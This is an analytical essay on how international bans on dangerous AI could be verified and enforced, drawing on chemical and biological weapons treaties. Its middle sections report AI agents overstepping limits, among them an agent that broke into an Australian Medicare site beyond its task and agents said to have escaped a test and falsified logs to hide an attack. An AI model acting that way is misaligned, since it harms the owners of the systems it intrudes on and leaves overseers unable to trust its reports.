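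This makes a slow response much more dangerous. More than two years passed between Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's admission, and the work continued afterwards. Even the run of 10²⁷ operations would have finished in a third of that time. If investigators learned of an AI project as late as they learned of Biopreparat, they would probably find a finished system, and the government that owned it could copy the weights before agreeing to delete them.

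An accident might give earlier warning, as the one at Sverdlovsk did. AI agents can get out of a test and attack other people's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and the victims would have good reason to investigate. But other governments could survive the accident at Sverdlovsk, while the people who most fear superintelligence think humanity might not survive the first serious AI accident.

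How much a secret project could gain also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. *Plan A* would let openly monitored projects keep improving, and Rodriguez and Cox argue that a covert project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up. The MIRI draft would halt everyone else's progress, so a cheat with a few thousand chips could overtake them. But the monitored projects in *Plan A* would have enormous numbers of chips, and any government that left the agreement could immediately use its share for banned work.

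A treaty could reduce both dangers by scrapping the chips. The MIRI drafters acknowledge that leaving the chips in place may make breakout time too short. They estimate that a country without chips or the factories to make them might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because they have so many other uses.

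## Accusations, attribution and propaganda under a ban

A government that discovers a secret programme still has to convince other governments. It may have to establish whether a violation occurred, who committed it, and what the response should be, and settling one of these questions doesn't settle the others. After the Salisbury poisoning, the OPCW's laboratories confirmed what the poison was but not where it came from, and members never agreed on a penalty.

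*Attribution* means establishing who is responsible for a prohibited act. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) acquired a standing body for this only because of the war in Syria, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still has none.

### How the OPCW began naming attackers

In 2014 the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to Syria to look into reports of chlorine attacks. The mission could conclude that someone had used chemical weapons, or probably had, but it had no mandate to say who. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with American and Russian support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to determine who was responsible. The Trench recounts that the mechanism corrected some of the mission's findings, confirmed most of them, and usually identified Syrian forces as the attackers.

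The mechanism needed the Council to renew it, and Syria's ally Russia had a veto. *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that Russia blocked a renewal on 24 October 2017 but did not rule out changing its position once the mechanism had finished its work. The mechanism then blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. On 16 November, Russia vetoed a second attempt to renew it, which 11 of the 15 members supported. The next day Russia vetoed Japan's proposal to extend it by only 30 days, and the mechanism closed.

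Russia said the investigators' methods needed reform. It complained, accurately, that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun, which they considered too dangerous. But a rival proposal that Russia backed won only four of the nine votes it needed.

Britain and its allies took the question to the OPCW because no member has a veto there. In June 2018 a special conference voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to have the agency's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Members first defeated five amendments, according to SIPRI. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, which would have returned the task to the body where Russia had just blocked it.

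The resulting Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. Its mandate covers only Syria, though OPCW staff can also help other members investigate attacks on their own territory if asked.

### What the findings led to

By January 2026 the team had issued five reports identifying the attackers in seven cases, according to Defence24. The latest, OPCW (2026), finds reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine about 300 metres from a hospital at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring at least 35 people. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. They traced the helicopter to Hama airbase and to the unit that controlled it.

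"Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for international inquiries and is lower than a criminal court's. The team can't force anyone to hand over evidence, and it doesn't make the final decision on whether a country has broken the treaty. It reports to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and it passes evidence to a UN body that prepares criminal cases.

The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. A year later members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. No member had received this penalty before, Newsday notes, but Reuters (2026) calls it largely symbolic. In November 2023 members voted for collective measures to stop transfers of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria. The EU has imposed sanctions on officials and scientists linked to the programme.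 Assad's government continued to deny the attacks and did not give up its hidden weapons.

Syria regained its vote in July 2026, after a new government let the inspectors in. Abdulghany (2026) reports in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* that 67 countries sponsored the decision, which passed by consensus.

Evidence obtained with the new government's cooperation also supports the earlier findings. cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* reports that some of the munitions found in 2026 resemble those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and that Syria says it has arrested 18 people connected with the old programme. Attribution did little to restrain Assad, but it preserved evidence that courts may now be able to use.

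### The laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, about two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia told the Security Council that it had found evidence of an American-backed biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had paid to improve many of these laboratories, but said the money was for securing dangerous samples and detecting outbreaks. Other governments rejected the charge and accused Russia of using the BWC to spread disinformation, as Bijl and colleagues recount.

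Russia then tried both of the treaty's procedures. It called an Article V meeting, held in Geneva in September 2022. Ukraine and the United States replied to Russia's questions, but members disagreed about whether the replies were good enough, and the meeting ended without a joint conclusion. Russia next complained to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

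Russia has not published convincing evidence for its charge. The UN's disarmament chief told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. No neutral body with the authority to clear Ukraine ever examined the laboratories. Russia can therefore keep claiming that Western governments blocked an investigation, and a government that distrusts both sides has no independent report to rely on.

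Cuba's charge that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest ended similarly. BWC members met for three days in August 1997 to discuss it and reached no official conclusion. Raymond Zilinskas, who later wrote the history of the Soviet programme with Leitenberg, reviewed the scientific evidence and discredited the charge, but his review had no official standing.

An official investigator would have helped Ukraine but probably wouldn't have silenced Russia. Investigators kept finding that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, and L'Orient Today notes that Syria and Russia repeatedly denied it. The Investigation and Identification Team considered the former Syrian government's explanations but could obtain no concrete information to support them. Findings like these are most useful to governments that haven't taken a side, and even they may prefer not to act. When 34 members abstained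 on suspending Syria's voting rights, the team's first report had been available to them for a year.

### When most alarms are false

An AI treaty could produce many false suspicions without anyone lying. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres and 2% of them, or 20, are breaking the rules. A monitoring test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the sites that comply:

20 × 0.90 = 18 violators flagged

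980 × 0.05 = 49 compliant sites flagged

18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 0.27

Only about 27% of the flagged sites are violators. The test is fairly accurate, but compliant sites outnumber violators by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. The result depends heavily on how common cheating is:

| Sites in violation | Violators among sites flagged once | Violators among sites flagged by two independent tests |
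|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. A weather simulation that sets off a false alarm on a power meter might also set one off on a sensor that measures the current to each chip, so inspectors would do better to follow an electrical alarm with interviews or a rerun of the declared job. The table also implies that if a treaty deterred most cheating, so that violations fell from 2% to 0.1%, nearly every first alarm would be false.

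Inspectors should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of a violation. A government that wanted to smear a rival could publish the rival's flagged sites without inventing anything. The MIRI draft would require the treaty's technical agency to share its raw data with the United States and China, so both would have the list of flagged sites.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had told the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, but nobody had ordered it to break in. When the site blocked access to some of the data, the agent found a way to run its own commands on the server and read files that weren't public.

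Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the dates from documents that the government gave to parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks in |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
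| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw and takes the site offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Australia announces it |

OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it, which it did by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. It said it had spent those four weeks validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. At a parliamentary hearing, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have become known without the email.

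Attribution was easy in this case because OpenAI confessed. Services Australia could search its own records for further activity, but it learned the intruder's identity from the company. If OpenAI had kept quiet and Australia had noticed the intrusion itself, investigators might reasonably have suspected a criminal or a foreign spy agency.

The confession left some facts unsettled. When the government announced the breach, it said the agent's contacts with three other official websites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has since confirmed its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites.

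The harm was small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia is still considering whether the breach was a crime and whether to require companies to report such incidents, a rule OpenAI says it would welcome.

### Who is responsible for what a model does

Suppose an AI treaty banned attacks on critical infrastructure, and an American company's model broke into a Chinese power grid. Even if Chinese investigators recognised the model, there would be at least four possible explanations: the US government ordered the attack, the company ordered it, someone stole the weights and used them, or an AI agent acted without orders.

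The intrusion could look identical from inside the power grid in every case, but the fair response would be very different. If Washington ordered the attack, it broke the treaty. If the company acted on its own, the US government should prosecute it, and would be at fault for refusing. A thief might have no connection with the United States, and might even be Chinese. If an agent acted without orders, the company may have been negligent, because it decided what the agent could reach and how closely to watch it.

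At Kafr Zeita, the use of a helicopter narrowed the list of suspects because the Syrian opposition had no helicopters. An attack using a copied AI model may leave no similar clue. The developer's records could show which customer used the model and when, but they would not cover someone who ran stolen or openly published weights on other computers.

A treaty could avoid part of the problem by making each government responsible for any powerful model developed on its territory, whoever misused it. China would then have to prove only which model was used in the attack on the grid. Governments would have a strong reason to make companies guard their weights, but they would also be held responsible when a model was stolen despite their efforts to protect it, and they might be less willing to admit a theft.

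### Secret and fabricated evidence

In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. His main source was an Iraqi defector whom German intelligence had questioned in secret and whom the Americans had not been able to interview. The defector later admitted making the story up.

An accuser may have good reasons to keep evidence secret, even when the charge is true. If a government learned of an illegal training run from an engineer, publishing her account could get her killed. An independent team can examine the evidence in confidence, though other governments still have to trust the team. The public version of the Kafr Zeita report blacks out some names, but it explains how the investigators handled their evidence. They also consulted experts from different countries who had not previously worked on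 the incident.

Those investigators also considered whether someone had staged the attack. They examined evidence including chloride in the corrosion inside the cylinder and the loss of zinc from its brass valve. A forger would have had to reproduce these chemical effects as well as put a cylinder in the right place.

Computer records are easier to fake because anyone who controls the machine may be able to change them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents tried to hide the Hugging Face attack by falsifying logs. A rival could also plant a copy of a developer's weights on a server to make the developer look guilty. Recorders that both sides trusted would make this harder, but they would cover only declared data centres.

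### Accusing a rival in order to leave

The CWC and the BWC both let a member withdraw with about three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Cheating by a rival is an obvious reason to give. In 2019 the United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of violating it. Its NATO allies supported the charge and Russia denied it. But the treaty also stopped the United States from matching China's missiles, and some analysts thought this mattered more to the US government, which would make the accusation a pretext even if it was true.

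A government that thought it was close to a decisive lead in AI would be much more tempted to make a false accusation. It could claim to have secret proof of a rival's project, leave the treaty, and start training on chips it already owned. The rival would then have a real reason to leave too, so a false accusation could end the ban as easily as a true one.

A treaty with inspectors gives other members a way to test an accusation of cheating. They can tell the accuser to request an inspection, and if the accuser refuses, they have some reason to doubt the accusation. But under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. The test would therefore fail in a dispute between those two, where a false accusation would do the most damage.

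### What a violator would face

The two treaties and the draft ban on superintelligence provide for very different penalties:

| | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| **CWC, Article XII** | The conference of members, with the Executive Council recommending any suspension | Loss of rights, collective measures such as trade limits, and referral of grave cases to the UN |
| **BWC, Article VI** | The UN Security Council | An investigation, then whatever the Council can agree on |
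| **MIRI draft, "protective actions"** | Any party that believes it has found a violator | Disruption of the project, including force as a last resort |

Under Article XII, the Executive Council first asks a member to correct the problem by a deadline, and the conference can then suspend the member's rights if the member fails to do so. This gives an honest government time to explain itself, but it also let Assad's government keep its vote for nine months after the Council's demand. Neither treaty authorises its members to attack a violator.

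*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, but allows much stronger ones because its drafters think a single violation could kill everyone and a slow response would be useless. It also aims to stop countries that never joined. If the drafters are right about the danger, waiting for a vote in The Hague would be reckless. Investigators published their report on the Kafr Zeita attack more than nine years after it happened, whereas a banned training run could finish in weeks.

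But a government that attacked after one alarm from the test in the example would hit a compliant data centre nearly three times out of four. The American bombing of the Sudanese pharmaceutical plant, which Lewis cites, is a precedent for this kind of mistake. The draft would be safer if it required a quick independent finding, perhaps within a few days, before any attack and let inspectors enter the site without either power's consent. A government that was certain a catastrophe was hours away would probably ignore that rule, but most cases would leave more time.

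### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to build something more modest, a direct line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. An earlier attempt failed. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says China naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Both governments became more interested in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

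The United States and China announced the channel after Trump and Xi's summit in September. The White House statement refers to "SI incidents", short for Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The governments also need to agree on what they would report. Paul Triolo, a China specialist who spoke to VOA, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which would cover something like the Medicare breach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the trigger to be a more serious incident, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says both leaders should be told quickly about any incident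 affecting nuclear command systems.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

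A working channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders, Washington could warn Beijing before investigators there concluded that the US government had attacked. But a government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident, and the announced plans include no way to check such a claim.

Governments also can't warn each other about incidents they haven't heard of. Triolo points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report incidents. Even with those rules, some warnings would still be late, since OpenAI took up to eight weeks to record the Medicare breach.

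## Which model fits which proposed ban

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would prohibit nothing. Five proposals go further, and three tests help to show whether a verified ban, a norm-only ban or neither would suit each of them:

- **Observability.** Can outsiders observe something that closely tracks the banned thing?
- **Tolerance.** How much undetected cheating could the rest of the world live with?
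- **Access.** Would governments and companies accept the access that inspectors need?

A verified ban like the Chemical Weapons Convention is a good model when a proposed ban does well on both observability and access. If it does badly on either, it may still be worth having as a norm, provided the world can tolerate some cheating or cheats have little to gain.

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that one party might confirm about another's AI, including the properties of a training run, the results of capability tests and the uses of a finished model. Some are easier to check than others. Inspectors can count chips, but a test result depends on the testers' skill, and a model's uses are visible mainly to whoever runs it.

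Tolerance matters because even good inspectors miss things. The world could probably survive a few illegal hacking tools, but perhaps not one illegal superintelligence.

| Proposed ban | Observability | Tolerance for cheating | Access | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling on training scale** | Good for large sites | Low | Difficult, but conceivable | Verified ban with a high ceiling |
| **Models that design pathogens or poisons** | Poor | Moderate for poisons, very low for contagious germs | Unlikely for small laboratories | Norm-only ban, with checks on physical production |
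| **Autonomous hacking** | Attacks often leave traces, abilities don't | Moderate | Spy agencies would refuse | Norm-only ban on certain attacks |
| **AI control of nuclear launch** | Almost none | Very low | Armed forces would refuse | Norm-only ban |
| **Fully automated AI research** | Computing is visible, automation mostly isn't | Very low, if progress could run away | Partial, inside a few companies | Neither yet |

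### A ceiling on training scale

A compute ceiling is the best candidate for a verified ban, but only if it is high enough. Outside observers can find most unconcealed facilities with at least 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 of these chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. A developer could exceed any lower ceiling within a year at a site too small for outsiders to find reliably.

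A high ceiling would also go out of date. If training became three times more efficient each year, a treaty that started at 1.6 × 10²⁶ would have to come down to MIRI's level of 10²⁴ in about four and a half years to keep the same models out of reach. Inspectors would then need to find the small sites too. A verified ceiling could therefore gain governments several years, perhaps more if they also managed to restrict research into better training methods.

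Access would depend partly on which country lost more from the deal. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, but finds that China's best models are about six and a half months behind. If both countries stopped at the same ceiling, China could catch up and the United States would lose its lead. But Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

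Where to set the ceiling on training runs could also cause trouble. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Similarly, a ceiling just above China's largest training run would restrict larger American runs but no existing Chinese ones.

China already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some of its civil nuclear plants, which *Local detours on a narrow path* cites as a possible precedent. But China chooses which plants to offer, and the inspectors don't visit its weapons sites. A training ceiling would have to cover military data centres as well.

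The historical record is a more basic reason for doubt. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear weapons. A government that accepted a training ceiling would have a partial substitute, because it would keep every model below the ceiling, but that won't reassure generals who expect the models above it to decide the next war.

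ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't copy American developers' methods and learn from their models. Limits on American companies' computing would therefore shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, so the United States could act without a treaty. This might work for a modest slowdown. Under a permanent ceiling, though, China would eventually reach the same limit and have no obligation to stop.

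### Models that design pathogens or poisons

The drug company generated 40,000 candidate poisons on its own server in less than six hours. Satellites and chip registers would not have detected it. Using AI to design germs may be just as hard to detect. Lewis reports that in August 2026 American researchers used AI to design new viruses, though only to combat bacteria such as E. coli. A laboratory designing a virus to attack people might use much the same equipment.

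The two existing treaties already cover part of this. If a government trains a model to design a nerve agent for its army, it is developing a chemical weapon, whatever software it uses. Members could state this explicitly and also ban publishing any model made for that purpose. They wouldn't need a new inspectorate to take either step.

Inspectors would do better to look for laboratories than for models. A pathogen designed on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes it, which takes materials, equipment and usually some skill. Lewis argues that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but doesn't remove the difficulties of using them, and that governments should ask how to supplement treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. A working inspection system for that convention would probably do more to enforce this ban than any rule about models.

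But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for more than fourteen years. The risk of cheating is tolerable for poisons, since a government that wants a nerve agent can already make VX. It is much worse for a contagious germ, because a single release could kill people in every country. The case for a norm-only ban here, despite that risk, is that inspecting AI models wouldn't work.

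American law is another obstacle, because the United States could sign a treaty banning dangerous models and then struggle to enforce it against its own researchers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It also treats government restrictions on releasing open models as a *prior restraint*, a limit on speech before anyone has spoken, which American courts rarely allow.

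### Autonomous hacking

An AI system that finds a weakness in a hospital's computers could help the hospital repair it or help a criminal break in. Banning the ability to find such weaknesses would take away a useful defence. It would also require spy agencies to let rivals examine their hacking tools, and the tools would stop working once the rivals knew how to block them. This leaves a ban on particular uses, such as letting an AI agent attack a hospital or a power grid.

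The White House accord of September 2026 includes a weaker version. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". The wording covers the accidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. It doesn't obviously cover a company that sells a hacking agent to an intelligence service, since the hacking would be intended.

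An executive order from June 2026 set up a process for developers to give the US government access to models up to thirty days before release, but the White House has decided to keep the framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, such as a level of automated hacking ability. She points out that the government used to publish the encryption strength at which export controls began, while keeping its own testing methods classified. A public threshold would also be useful for an international norm, since other governments can't adopt a standard they haven't seen.

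In 2015 UN members endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging one another's critical infrastructure, and a year later hackers whom Western governments link to Russia cut the power in part of Kyiv. A norm against using AI for such attacks would probably restrain deliberate attackers no better. The norm would be more useful against accidents, because neither the US nor the Chinese government wants an AI agent to attack a foreign power grid without orders. Both could require their companies to contain such agents and report any that escape.

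### AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a political commitment with no inspections. After Xi's meeting with Trump in September 2026, the Chinese government said more generally that AI must remain under human control.

The 2024 promise seems almost impossible to verify. Inspectors would need to examine the software in each country's nuclear command system, and what they learned could help an enemy disable it. They would also have to watch how officers behave in a crisis, and even then they would struggle to tell an officer who always approves the computer's recommendation from one who has considered it carefully and agrees.

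A government has little reason to violate this ban, because doing so would mean trusting its own survival to a machine that might be wrong. In the cheating model used earlier, the gain from a violation would usually be small or negative. Of the five bans, this one therefore fits the norm-only model best, even though it is the hardest to verify and one violation could start a nuclear war, which would normally be a strong argument for inspections.

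The one serious exception is a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders in a surprise attack. It may want a system that can retaliate without them, so it does have something to gain from automation. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, called Perimeter. The norm would be under the most pressure in such a country, which is also where a false alarm would be most dangerous.

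The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep full control of that decision and still rely on a false warning produced by AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that some language models, including one from DeepSeek, are more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. According to the same article, Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026 over intelligence that an AI system had produced and that turned out to be false.

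Governments could extend the norm by promising that people will check any AI-generated warning against an independent source before acting on it. They couldn't prove they were keeping the promise, but each would benefit from keeping it.

### Fully automated AI research

A company's computing use is fairly easy to measure, but it is much harder to judge whether people are directing its research. AI already does a lot of the work at frontier developers, and a company could satisfy a ban on fully automated research by paying someone to approve each experiment without reading it.

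A treaty could ban the research itself, so an inspector wouldn't need to know whether a person or a program had the idea. *Article VIII* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict improvements to the methods for building frontier models, training across scattered or consumer machines, AI research beyond machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. But the restrictions would cover a large part of computer science, and Mark and Scher describe classifying AI research as a "classic prior restraint" under American law.

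Reporting is more attainable. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an American campaign group, proposes that developers confidentially tell the US government every quarter how far they have automated their research and what human oversight remains. They would report any material change within four business days. Fist and colleagues would also have the government decide in advance what level of automation is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed it, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

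Neither plan is a ban, and neither lets another country check anything. But they could produce measurements that a ban would need, which matters because nobody has yet defined "fully automated" in a way an inspector could apply. Until somebody does, the best international check is probably a limit on training compute. Automated researchers need chips to run their experiments, so the limit would indirectly restrict some of what they could achieve.

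Quarterly reports may not be frequent enough. If AI research sped up to four times its present pace, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would fit between two reports. The four-day rule would help only if the company recognised the change when it happened. People who expect a runaway acceleration would see this as a reason to prohibit the research before anyone can measure the danger, while those who don't would see little reason to accept such a broad ban. The evidence can't yet settle the disagreement.

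### Inspecting only what inspectors can see

Negotiators can combine the two models. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this, with a broad ban based on purpose and routine inspections of the chemicals and facilities on its lists. An AI treaty could likewise prohibit any use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction but inspect only large computing clusters.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a design along these lines, although it would regulate large models more than ban them. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and management, and an international network of safety institutes could pause their work if it found unacceptable risks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that an international agency monitor each country's rules for frontier AI, backed by a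 non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips. The chip agreement could give countries a reason to join if members could buy chips more easily than outsiders.

People may assume that a clean inspection report covers more than the inspectors checked. OPCW inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons, but less than six months later Britain accused Russia of using an undeclared one. A clean report on a country's data centres would likewise be poor evidence that nobody there was designing a virus on a small server, so inspectors should state what they haven't checked.

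Separate treaties might make it clearer which model fits which ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, puts many measures in one text but expects that in practice different treaties would cover different parts. A promise about nuclear launch could then take effect without waiting for negotiators to agree on chip inspections.

### A norm first, inspectors later

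Governments can also agree to a ban now and add inspections when the technology is ready. The ban on poison gas is a partly encouraging precedent, since diplomats did eventually add inspectors, but it took them 68 years, from 1925 to 1993. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have waited more than fifty years for inspections and were still arguing about the terms of verification talks in late 2026.

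Waiting can make inspections harder to get. Genetic engineering was barely beginning when governments signed the biological weapons treaty in 1972. By the time they negotiated seriously over inspections in the 1990s, the biotechnology industry had valuable secrets to protect. AI companies already have such secrets, and armed forces are likely to use AI in more places every year. A government that has already received credit for signing a ban also has less reason to agree to inspections later.

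Nuclear negotiators worked in the opposite order. *Article III*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency existed for more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty could assign it tasks. No equivalent body exists for AI. Governments could start one with a small task, such as counting the chips in data centres that volunteer, before they agree on what to prohibit. If they sign a norm first, they should at least include a deadline for inspections and a penalty for missing it, such as losing the right to buy advanced chips from other members.

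### Announcing large training runs

A less ambitious agreement, which Mark Daley describes in an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, would replace the ban with advance warning. The United States and China would each declare any training run above an agreed size before it began. A joint secretariat would compare the declarations with chip inventories and data centre records, and could ask for managed access if they didn't match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

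Both countries could keep developing AI, so they would give up much less than under a ceiling. Each would be less likely to be surprised by the other. If Beijing knew that an American developer was about to train an enormous model, it wouldn't have to rely on rumours and might avoid an expensive emergency programme of its own. The two sides would also develop the chip registers and train the inspectors that a later ban would need.

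The Cold War offers some precedents. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1987 they agreed on permanent centres for exchanging warnings. From 1988 they gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. In 2013 they agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 Barack Obama used them to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. But voluntary arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

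Daley writes that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." He says his bargain would work only if both sides expect that development will continue and that a small lead won't turn into lasting dominance.

Notification also doesn't stop a dangerous training run, so it shouldn't be presented as a ban. It would do little to reassure someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. It could even make a race worse, since a government that learned of a rival's giant training run might respond with a bigger one. Notification is still the most attainable form of verified agreement for frontier AI, because governments would have to disclose training runs but not stop them.

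### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats verification as indispensable because the countries involved don't trust each other. The version published in a journal in July 2026 adds that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks the two countries could make a deal without trust if it included shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

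Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that China wants international limits on military AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and officials will make the United States comply. Soviet cheating under the biological weapons treaty shows that the worry is reasonable, though it can't establish what Chinese leaders intend. Their argument is strong against a norm-only ceiling on training but weaker against a verified one, if inspectors would catch the cheating in time.

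In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues draw lessons from five security arrangements, including the chemical and biological treaties. They stress strong verification and institutions that can adapt to new technology. These are sensible lessons for people designing a treaty, but governments reached some agreement in all five cases, so the cases can't show how often rivals in a similar position failed to reach any.

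Lewis is the most sceptical about getting that far. He says an agreement needs three things: a shared perception of the threat among leaders, a consensus that it needs action, and a small number of participants. At the end of August 2026 he judged that China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously. Xi and Trump agreed to a dialogue a few weeks later, which counts somewhat against that judgement, though agreeing to talk is a much smaller step than accepting inspectors. His argument is convincing for a training ceiling but much less so for nuclear launch, where the 2024 statement shows that American and Chinese leaders already share a fear.

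The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, disagree with the sceptics, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Whether restraint is rational depends on what leaders think they would gain by racing. Here is an invented example, with higher numbers better for the government making the choice:

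| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race, expecting to win** | 5 | 1 |
| **Race, fearing loss of control** | 2 | 1 |

A government that expects to win does better by racing, no matter what its rival does. One that fears losing control does better by restraining itself, as long as it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same.

Inspections can give a government that expects to win a reason not to race. Suppose it races in secret, inspectors catch it with probability *d*, and its rival then races too. Its expected result is 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which is no better than the 3 it gets from restraint once *d* reaches 50%. So Martin and Kelly's argument for restraint could hold even for a fairly ambitious government, but only if verification works and the rival can still catch up after discovering the cheating. If the first country to cheat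 gains a lead that nobody can reverse, being caught does it no harm, so inspectors have to stop the training run before it finishes.
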